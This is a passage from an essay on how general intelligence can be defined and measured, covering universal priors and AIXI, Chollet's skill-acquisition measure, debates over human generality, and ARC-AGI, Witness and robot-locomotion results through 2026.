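Hibbard's method can give most of the weight to any chosen environment, such as the auction. It uses a machine on which the one-digit program "1" simulates the auction. Every other environment needs a program that starts with, say, twenty zeros, followed by the program it would have had on an ordinary machine. Other programs with fewer than twenty zeros before their first 1 do nothing. The auction now has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have a weight of less than one in a million. If we divide our agents' scores by ten to keep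 them between 0 and 1, A gets about 0.10 and B about 0.15, however well A does everywhere else.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this kind of argument against AIXI, Hutter's own ideal agent. AIXI must start with some action, so we can write an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. If we then choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The paper also proves that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some machine brings its score as close as we like to the maximum.

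Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so we cannot avoid weights by looking for one that does. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads them to that situation and then rewards one and punishes the other. Dominance is possible only within a narrower set of environments, such as our maze, card game and auction.

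Their results also reveal a gap in the argument from regularity. Suppose AIXI starts out nearly certain that it will never get another reward if it departs from a particular routine. Following the routine produces no evidence against this belief, so AIXI continues unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero. In a game that rewards each correct prediction of a binary digit, AIXI could get stuck in a routine that is right only one time in three, although random guesses would be right half the time. Solomonoff induction recovers from a bad starting point because the next observation arrives whatever the learner predicted, but an agent has to try an action to find out what it leads to. Yudkowsky's condition, that the future bears a compact relation to the past, is therefore not enough for an agent to do well. The agent must also explore, and the environment must allow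 it to recover from some mistakes.

Leike and Hutter mention a version of AIXI with extra exploration whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible, whichever machine it starts with. But it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap it can never leave, because the best possible performance there is very poor.

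The usual reply to the reference-machine objection is that the machines it relies on are contrived, and that natural ones would give roughly similar results. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they reported that natural choices of machine did not much affect the ranking of their simple agents either.

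This is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and it is hard to say exactly what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to settle this by considering how easily each machine can simulate the others, but the calculation has no solution. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if a short translator lets it run an ordinary machine's programs and another short translator lets the ordinary machine run its programs. The machine that traps AIXI in a routine can pass this test. One of the translators needs only about ten bits to keep AIXI in the routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The other translator is also short if the routine and the ordinary machine are simple.

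Hibbard therefore looks to the physical world for a standard and recommends an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because people describe the physical world largely with numbers. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) also proves a no-free-lunch result for a version of the measure with finite environments. According to the 2009 paper, all agents get the same score if no environment ever returns to an earlier state and all environments with the same number of states have equal weight. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

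That is Yudkowsky's condition again, now applied to the measure. It rules out the even weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem but allows many others. The reference-machine objection refutes the idea that mathematics alone can supply the weights, but it is a much weaker objection to choosing them openly and checking whether other reasonable choices give the same ranking.

### Chollet's measure of learning

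Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter answered that they did not care how an agent works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Chollet rejects this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that developers can produce any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so a program's skill may reflect their intelligence rather than its own. We can safely infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things too, but we cannot infer the same of a program written to play chess.

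Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. An assessor has to specify a scope of tasks and account for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already met. Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game. One scores 90 points out of 100 after a million practice games, and the other scores 80 after fifty. The first is more skilled, but by this definition the second is more intelligent, provided its developers had not built in knowledge of similar games. The weather forecasters Ann and Ben show why such head starts matter, since Ann recognised the sticky weather sooner only because of her prior.

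He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, since nothing in the game is new to it. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs, even in new photographs, generalises locally. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. People show what he calls extreme generalisation, because they can handle new tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before.

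A fair test of the broader kinds of generalization needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers can solve the problems themselves and program in the solutions, as a programmer did in the 1960s with the geometric analogies found in IQ tests. Chollet designed ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles, to meet this requirement.

In 2017 he had denied that general intelligence exists. He now used the term for extreme generalisation over the range of human experience, but called it general only "in a limited sense". He also remarked that people today handle situations that nobody faced during human evolution, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument about the Moon. He still did not consider it reasonable for AI to aim for universality, the ability to handle any task that could practically arise in our universe.

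His definition is a clear improvement on a plain average of skills, but it requires someone to draw the line between priors and experience. Rats readily connect illness with taste because of what happened to millions of their ancestors. If we count this tendency as a prior, the rat needs very little experience to learn which food to avoid, but if we count its ancestors' lives as experience, it is a very slow learner. The same problem arises for a language model trained on much of the internet before its test, and how we classify that training could determine whether the model ranks above or below a person.

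### Majumdar's demand for weights

Our two agents also illustrate one of the theorems behind Majumdar's argument that "AGI" is undefined until someone specifies the tasks and their weights. If a claim has to hold for all weights, only the agent's worst score matters, because someone could put all the weight on that task. A would then get 2 and B would get 3, so B would rank higher despite doing far worse in the maze and the card game. Adding one impossible task would bring both down to zero. He concludes that we should state the weights and take an average.

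He lists nine conditions that an AGI must meet. For instance, it must do well on most tasks, benefit from practice on other tasks, and know how likely it is to succeed. It must also do better with external tools than without them, by a fixed margin. Oddly, this means that a system with perfect scores and no tools would not qualify.

He describes his result on fragility as showing that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can stop a system from qualifying, but the proof has to move more weight onto tasks the system cannot do than the share of failures the definition allows. If an AGI may fail at 5 per cent of tasks, the theorem guarantees a loss of status only for shifts of more than 5 per cent. A system that already fails at 4 per cent could lose its status after a shift of just over 1 per cent, but one that never fails under the original weights would need a shift of more than 5 per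 cent.

Majumdar therefore concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. He is right that such forecasts are incomplete, but they may still be informative. Economists have a similar problem measuring national output. They need prices to add cars to haircuts, and different reasonable prices can give different growth rates. But if a country makes twice as much of nearly everything, its economy has grown whichever of those prices we use. Similarly, a forecast that machines will be better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work depends little on how we weight the tasks.

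### Are humans general?

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed in December 2025 about the range of tasks that "general" should cover. LeCun called general intelligence an illusion, arguing that human abilities are uneven. According to The Decoder, he said that people are terrible at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore enough sequences of moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, noting that computers learned decades ago to do calculus, which people find hard, but robots still could not do what any cat can.

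In reply, Hassabis distinguished general from universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. But Hassabis's standard for generality, that a system could in principle learn anything computable, is too easy to meet. A program that tries every possible program in order of length, until one fits the data, can also learn anything computable given enough time. At a billion programs a second, checking all the 100-bit programs would take about 40 trillion years. A patient clerk with unlimited paper could do the same search by hand. Neither is very intelligent in any practical sense, so the ability to learn something eventually cannot be what makes people general. The standard does rule out some designs, such as a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance and could never learn anything else. But once an agent meets the standard, what matters is how much it can learn in the time it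 has.

Hassabis made a better argument by pointing to what people have invented, from chess to the Boeing 747. Their inventors had limited time and memory, although they also needed a culture.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, replied to Hassabis that people with limited resources can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true, but it is true of any physical system. For example, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ black-and-white pictures of 300 dots, and a typical rule for sorting them into two classes has no description much shorter than a table with an entry for each picture. Hibbard cites an estimate that the whole physical universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits, so it could not store even one of these tables. By the same argument, every possible machine would be a narrow specialist, so the argument cannot show that people are more specialised than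 they need to be, or that a broader mind is impossible. Nearly all the functions we cannot learn are also noise, like nearly all the data sets in the no-free-lunch average, and we lose nothing by being unable to sort pictures by a random table.

A better test is what share of tasks people can learn, counting only tasks that have some learnable order and matter to someone. Goldfeder and colleagues move towards this test when they propose building systems that adapt quickly to tasks with "utility", a condition meant to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks. They leave open how to define utility, and anyone who defines it will have to decide how much each task counts. They also grant that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of incredible things, which is most of what Yudkowsky meant by general.

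Magnus Carlsen's losses to chess programs show that the best human performance is not a natural upper limit. They don't show that he lacks general ability, because a specialist can beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. Legg and Hutter observed that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A human champion may do better on this measure despite losing every game, because a program that learns by playing against itself typically needs millions of games, more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

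Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist should outperform a generalist, because when a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. They say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers built it for that one problem.

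A generalist loses less when the tasks have more in common. Suppose a student has 100 hours to prepare for ten exams. If the subjects are unrelated, she can spend ten hours on each. But if 60 hours of reading and arithmetic help with all ten, and she divides the other 40 equally, she has 64 hours of useful preparation for each exam. A rival who spends all 100 hours on one subject will probably still beat her in it and lose to her in the other nine. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. The argument from effort is therefore a good reason to expect specialists to hold many individual records, but it does not show that broad ability has to be weak.

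They are right that it is circular to praise humans for a generality defined by human abilities. Chollet also used humans as his reference, but he said so openly and limited his claim accordingly. Yudkowsky's version avoids this circularity because he compares agents by the range of environments in which they do well, and a machine or an animal could do well in a wider range than humans. Bats, for example, navigate by echolocation far better than people do.

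### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) defends the everyday concept of intelligence without a formula, by comparing it to strength. When we say Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, we mean he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. We use one word because these abilities usually go together. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might be the better boxer and the other might lift more. In the same way, we can say Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but not whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

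On this view, intelligence is a useful concept because intellectual abilities are related. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which is nearly as high as the 0.76 he gives for the grip strength of people's two hands. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern and we pick two test-takers at random, the one with the higher mathematics score will also have the higher verbal score about three times out of four, so exceptions are common. Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but not extraordinary. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to find this surprisingly low for the world's best chess player, or surprisingly high for someone selected only for chess.

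Correlations also explain why the choice of weights often matters less than our example of two agents might suggest. If agents who do better in one environment usually do better in the others, most weightings will rank them similarly. The ranking will still depend on the weights when agents are close, as with Einstein and Beethoven, but usually not when they are far apart, as with Einstein and a toddler.

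*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* objects that psychologists' "g", the general factor behind these correlations, shows only that human abilities are correlated, not that humans are intelligent in every domain. This is correct, but Alexander doesn't need the stronger claim. Creatures that were all hopeless at chess could still differ in ways that made "more intelligent" a useful description of some of them.

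The greater difficulty is that correlations found in one population may not hold in another. Alexander attributes the correlations in humans partly to causes that affect the whole brain, such as health, education and genes, just as age and hormones affect all of a person's muscles. Developers can build a machine without any such common cause. Legg and Hutter noted that a program made of separate routines for shapes, number sequences and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. An IQ test can therefore be a good measure for people but a bad one for that program, because the program's score doesn't correlate with its other abilities as people's scores do.

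To show that the correlations extend to some machines, Alexander points out that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both the verbal and the mathematical parts of the SAT. He attributes this to larger networks and more training data, which improve many skills at once. That makes the correlation more likely to extend to other tasks, but three models from one company and two parts of one exam are a small sample. If new models improved at exams but not at work very different from exams, "more intelligent" would be a poor summary of the change.

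## How far present AI systems carry their abilities into new environments

Someone who learned to drive in London and rents a car in Paris will probably steer and brake without trouble, because cars respond the same way in both cities. She is more likely to make mistakes at junctions, because French traffic keeps to the right. In that case, her skill depends on regularities that also hold outside London, and it fails where one of them no longer holds. If she could no longer steer because the street signs were in French, we would conclude that she had learned to rely on superficial features of London.

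AI systems that carry their abilities into new environments should likewise cope with changes in appearance and fail where a regularity they rely on is missing. This is hard to test because many of them have trained on much of the internet, so researchers can rarely be sure that a task is new to them. Researchers have therefore invented new puzzles, changed the rules of old ones and generated robot bodies that a controller has never moved.

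### What an agent must know to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it can reach a wide enough range of goals that take several steps. The model is an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each next state is, and someone who sees only the agent's choices can recover it. This result limits a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the world is its own best model. Brooks thought an agent could act intelligently by reacting to its surroundings, without learning an internal picture of them.

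The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows each action never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

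To extract the model, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals and note which option it picks. Suppose a robot has experience with a sticky door that opens on 80 per cent of pushes. We tell it to push the door 100 times and let it choose its goal, which is either that the door opens at most 70 times or that it opens more than 70 times. The robot must choose with its first action, perhaps by knocking for one option and ringing the bell for the other. A good agent will choose "more than 70". We then repeat this with higher numbers, and at about 80 the robot should switch to "at most".

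We can infer the robot's estimate for the door from the number at which it switches, without looking inside the robot. Even a robot only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible one would have to switch between about 75 and 85, because outside that range the worse option succeeds less than a tenth as often as the better one.

For a transition with true probability P, the theorem guarantees that

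|estimated P − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If δ is 0.1, we can estimate the door's 80 per cent probability to within 6 percentage points from an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and to within 0.6 from one that can handle 10,001. For an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the error at 101 steps could be as large as about half a percentage point, nearly five times the event's own probability. A generally capable agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents that failed badly at some goals, and the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

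Agents that optimize only for the next moment are an exception. Even perfect choices by such an agent do not determine a model, because choosing perfectly requires only information about which action is likelier to work, not how likely it is to work. The theorem also does not require the model to be a separate part of the agent. The model may exist only in the agent's pattern of choices, so Brooks could still be right about how engineers should build robots.

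An agent's generality is therefore limited by how learnable its environment is. Suppose nobody could estimate the door's 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points. By the formula, no agent could then come within 10 per cent of the best possible success rate on every goal of 37 steps, because its choices would reveal an estimate within that margin. This limit resembles Yudkowsky's condition that the future must bear a compact relation to the past, but it replaces "compact" with "learnable by this agent", which is what matters in practice.

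The theorem is about many goals in one environment, so it does not show that an ability will carry over to another environment. Treating a collection of games as one big environment does not solve this, because the proof needs a fully observed environment, and a player who doesn't know the rules of the current game cannot see its full state. We need experiments to find out whether abilities carry over.

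### ARC-AGI from 2019 to late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now calls his ARC puzzles ARC-AGI and has released three versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of recent commercial models.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Human results | Early AI score | Best commercial model by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
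| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, but with several steps or interacting rules | About 5 minutes per puzzle | 24% (2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Win a game that comes with no rules and no stated goal | At least 2 of 10 people finished each game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% |

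The early scores on the grid puzzles come from competitions in which programs run offline on limited hardware, so comparing them with the last column is not quite fair. Scores within the competitions rose almost as fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 as 24 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner a year later reached 91.25 per cent.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for the first five years, and making language models larger did little to raise scores. Scores rose in 2024 with programs that adjusted themselves to each puzzle while solving it, and with models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 that reason at length before answering.

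ARC-AGI-3 is a bigger change. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and block one another. As a practical test of novelty, ARC-AGI-3 counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test uses the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, since two games with a short joint solution share a lot of structure.

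To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. When the foundation says humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical participant would not have finished them all.

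In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 per cent on the games in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next two models. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one of ARC Prize's two set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that on 96 per cent of levels, the model used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to go on needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

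Astra's notes during play suggest how it managed this. It recorded objects, positions, rules and plans in a compact notation that it made up for each game. In another set-up, where it could run its own code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added rules for combat and for moving guards, and compared its predictions with what it saw. From the theorem, we would expect a capable player to have this kind of model, although the games don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

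### How much a player may remember

The foundation's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning, with memory features that the model's developer provides. The difference is large:

| Model | Own notes only | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
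| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes researchers' puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve old problems in mathematics but did badly at small puzzle games. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. When the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material instead of losing it, its score tripled. It also finished a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

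A model that loses its reasoning after each move is much like Otto without his notebook. People who use these systems will normally leave the memory switched on, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what the systems can do, while the left-hand column is better for comparing developers under equal conditions. In that column, a model with only its own notes now gets 81.2 per cent on games where every model scored below 1 per cent in the spring.

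### How much came from practice on similar puzzles

Part of the progress on the first two versions probably came from practice. A developer can have a model generate puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a new puzzle is rarely very different from one the model has already trained on. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it.

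Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training. The puzzle files use numbers for colours, and in a published line of its reasoning the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the code. This does not show how much the exposure raised its score. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Such a model cannot have much general knowledge, so a middling score on these puzzles does not prove broad ability.

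ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 private ones deliberately use different mechanics. In early trials, some kinds of preparation carried over poorly between games. Tools and strategies that researchers had developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another.

The best competition entries rely partly on preparation and partly on general ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It tries short series of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It does not train on the test games, so it learns about each game while playing it. But Frieder designed the method for these contests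 and trained one version on records of earlier runs. Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts what developers build in, so under that definition part of the score reflects Frieder's work rather than the system's intelligence.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Few situations at work or at home have these features.

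### Familiar puzzles with altered rules

Changing the rules of a familiar game can show whether a solver follows the rules it is given or relies on habits that suit the usual ones. *HardcoreLogic*, a 2025 paper by Jingcong Liang and colleagues, tests this by turning well-known kinds of logic puzzle into rarer variants. Models that did well on the standard puzzles did much worse on the variants. Most of the drop came from variants that were also more complex, which would slow a person down too. But the models also had trouble with small rule changes that made a puzzle no harder. Those failures suggest that their skill depended partly on the familiar rules, although the models tested are now several generations old.

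*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests players on puzzles whose rules are hidden. As in the video game of the same name, the player draws a path across a grid and submits it. If the path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the cells at fault. There are 17 private games with 20 levels each, and players learn the rules from small early levels. The human baseline comes from team members who had not seen the rules. They completed every level, but a few staff at an AI company are less representative than ARC Prize's 500 members of the public.

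The best of 18 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 24 per cent of the levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 per cent, in the same season that it nearly completed ARC-AGI-3. These figures understate the models' abilities, because a game ends at the first level a model fails, and all the later levels count as failures although the model never saw them. The models also could not run code. When Ning and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a set-up that allowed this, its score on the first five levels rose from 31 to 68, mostly because it could write programs that searched for a path.

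Their most useful experiment separates finding the rules from following them. They took eight public games and gave some runs a plain statement of the rules. Other runs got general advice of the same length, about observing carefully and testing ideas. The scores are for the first five levels, and 100 is roughly human efficiency:

| Model | No help | General advice | The actual rules |
|---|---|---|---|
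| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 completed every level in all 40 runs. It could apply unfamiliar rules almost perfectly but lacked a reliable way to discover them. Its failures came from missing information, like the driver's mistakes at junctions. The small open model Qwen did badly even when given the rules, so its failures have another cause. The same low score can therefore have very different causes, and we could only distinguish them by changing the conditions.

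Ning and colleagues then trained the small model on 22 other hidden-rule games. Four of the eight public test games recombined rules from the training games, and the other four used rules that the training games did not contain. The model improved on both kinds. On the private games, it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four quite different tests, which involved tasks such as breaking ciphers and choosing informative experiments. An even smaller model learned nothing from the same training.

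This is better evidence of transfer than a high score from a commercial model, because Ning and colleagues know exactly what they added to the training. But the transfer is modest, since the model still failed on 93 per cent of the private levels, and some of the "new" rules may have appeared in its original training on internet text.

### One controller for many bodies

Chollet doubted that a human brain could control an octopus's body. Nobody can test that, but engineers can easily move software from one robot to another. Yudkowsky had suggested training a program on randomly generated bodies, and two studies from 2025 did something similar for walking.

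Bo Ai, Liu Dai and colleagues, in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, generated about 1,000 simulated robots that differed in their limbs, proportions and how their joints moved. They trained controllers on random subsets of these robots and tested them on robots left out of the training. Controllers trained on more bodies did better on new ones. Adding bodies also helped them handle a much wider range of new robots than adding practice on the same bodies did. The controller trained on the whole collection then worked without further training on two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the two-legged H1.

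The comparison between more bodies and more practice matters most. If each controller had learned a separate skill for each body, training on many bodies would have helped little with a new one. The results suggest that the controllers learned something about walking that applies to many bodies.

In *LocoFormer*, Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal trained a controller that can move legged and wheeled robots it wasn't trained on, without precise information about how they are built. Its training took place in simulation, on many kinds of generated robots. It has a much longer memory than earlier controllers, so it can use what happened before the robot's last fall. It keeps the robot moving when someone adds weight or a motor fails. In extreme cases, the robot falls in early attempts and moves better in later ones.

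LocoFormer can fail at first in an unfamiliar body and then improve, which is the kind of evidence the octopus example lacked. People cannot change bodies, so there is no human baseline, and the natural comparison is with a controller that engineers have tuned for a single robot.

These studies show that skill in controlling a body need not be tied to one body, at least for walking and rolling. They do not show that a controller could manage any body. All these robots have rigid parts that push against the ground under ordinary gravity, and a random new robot from the same generator will often resemble several from training. A harder test would leave out a whole class, for example by training only on robots with four or more legs and testing on robots with two. A controller that had learned only to walk would very likely fail in the body of an octopus, which has no bones and lives in water.

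### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it is a mistake to conclude from such uneven results either that a system does not really think, because it fails a puzzle-game level that a person would find easy, or that it can do anything, because it gets a perfect score. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses fall roughly where ours do, and "strange" if they do not. They expect AI to be strange, sometimes showing superhuman insight and making surprising mistakes in the same field.

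The argument starts from a definition of general intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's. No finite being can reach every goal in every environment, so every intelligent being has gaps, and there is no reason for a machine's gaps to match ours. Humans cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by its own skills, and just as unfair for us to put a language model's server in a desert without electricity and call the model stupid. But a machine's good IQ score does not justify assuming that it has other abilities.

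They are right about single cases. A person who falls for an optical illusion is not blind, and a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still be good at law. But they claim only that such errors do not settle the matter on their own. That qualification is important because if we excused every failure as strange, no evidence could count against a claim of broad ability. We can avoid this by choosing a range of tasks beforehand and counting the failures. A system that fails at 20 of 1,000 varied tasks has odd gaps, but one that fails at 600 does not have broad ability over that range, even if it does the rest very well.

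Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider it hopeless to combine all these abilities into one unbiased score. *Witness* provides a small example of the difficulty. Fable 5 scores highest on the first five levels, but a version of GPT-6 Astra scores highest over all twenty and finishes whole games five times as often. Which of the two is the better puzzle solver depends on the measure, although both score far above the weakest models on every measure in the study.

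### Wider training or wider ability

A sceptic can accept every score so far and still deny that AI has become more general. They can argue that developers have trained their models on one kind of task after another, so fewer and fewer tests are really new to them. The models would then be familiar with more environments but no better in unfamiliar ones. If so, the scores are compatible with LeCun's view that there are only specialists, some of which now cover a great many kinds of task.

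In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper similarly argued that reasoning models work well only where their training covers the subject and a program can check the answers, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans is too strong. Richard Griggs and James Cox showed in 1982 that people usually fail an abstract puzzle about checking a rule but mostly solve it when the rule is about under-age drinking. The claim about models is a serious hypothesis, and Opus 5 became a test case for it.

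Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model's gain over its predecessor was far smaller on *Witness*, a private test, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who leads the *Witness* project, said that this would be consistent with training on puzzles of a particular type, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

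Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game may be an isolated lapse, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that there were broader gains. In the published results, Opus 5 solved 405 of the 1,700 private levels and its predecessor solved 203. We would not expect a model that had only practised for ARC-AGI-3 to double its success on hidden rules written by someone else. But if all of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 had been general, we would expect a larger gain on these levels. Most likely, training on one kind of puzzle made the model much better at that kind and somewhat better at others.

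Leaving a whole family of tasks out of training could help test whether training only adds familiar environments, as the sceptic holds, or builds a wider ability. A developer could train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one on every kind of interactive puzzle and the other on every kind except, say, those in which the player's own moves change the rules. The developer would then test both on new puzzles of the missing kind, written after training ended. If the sceptic is right, the second copy should do about as badly as a model with no puzzle training, however many other kinds of puzzle it had practised. If training builds a wider ability, the second copy should need only a little more experience than the first to reach the same level, and the gap should shrink as the variety of its other training grows.

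The walking robots have passed an easy version of this test, and the small model in *Witness* has narrowly passed a harder one. For the largest commercial models, only the developers can run the test, because nobody else knows what is in the training data.

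## Whether a better mind alone can keep raising intelligence

If wider training gives AI systems wider abilities, the ability to build better AI may be among them. Chollet wrote his 2017 essay to argue that this would not lead to explosive growth in intelligence. His argument, most of which MIRI's reply quotes, goes roughly like this:

1. A mind's intelligence depends on particular senses, surroundings, an upbringing and a kind of problem.
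2. Therefore, nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone.
3. Therefore, senses, surroundings and culture have to improve along with the brain, which takes a whole civilisation.
4. Civilisations get better at solving problems at a roughly steady pace, so intelligence will keep growing at that pace, even once AI contributes.

Yudkowsky accepted that every ability needs some suitable experience, which is the weak form of the formation claim. He also accepted that growth has limits, since even the smartest mind could not expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. But a limit matters in practice only if it is close. He compared this to a supernova, whose heat is finite but still too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

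Chollet compared improving only the brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. Suppose a bakery's belt carries 100 loaves an hour and its oven can bake 300. A faster belt could triple output before the oven became the limit. If the oven could bake only 100, a faster belt would not increase output at all. The comparison supports Chollet only if brains are not the slowest part of the system. He wrote that they had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

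### Why very intelligent people have not taken over the world

Chollet based part of his argument on people with exceptionally high IQs. If problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, he argued, these people would solve problems everyone had thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Boaz Barak was more sympathetic to Chollet on this point and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

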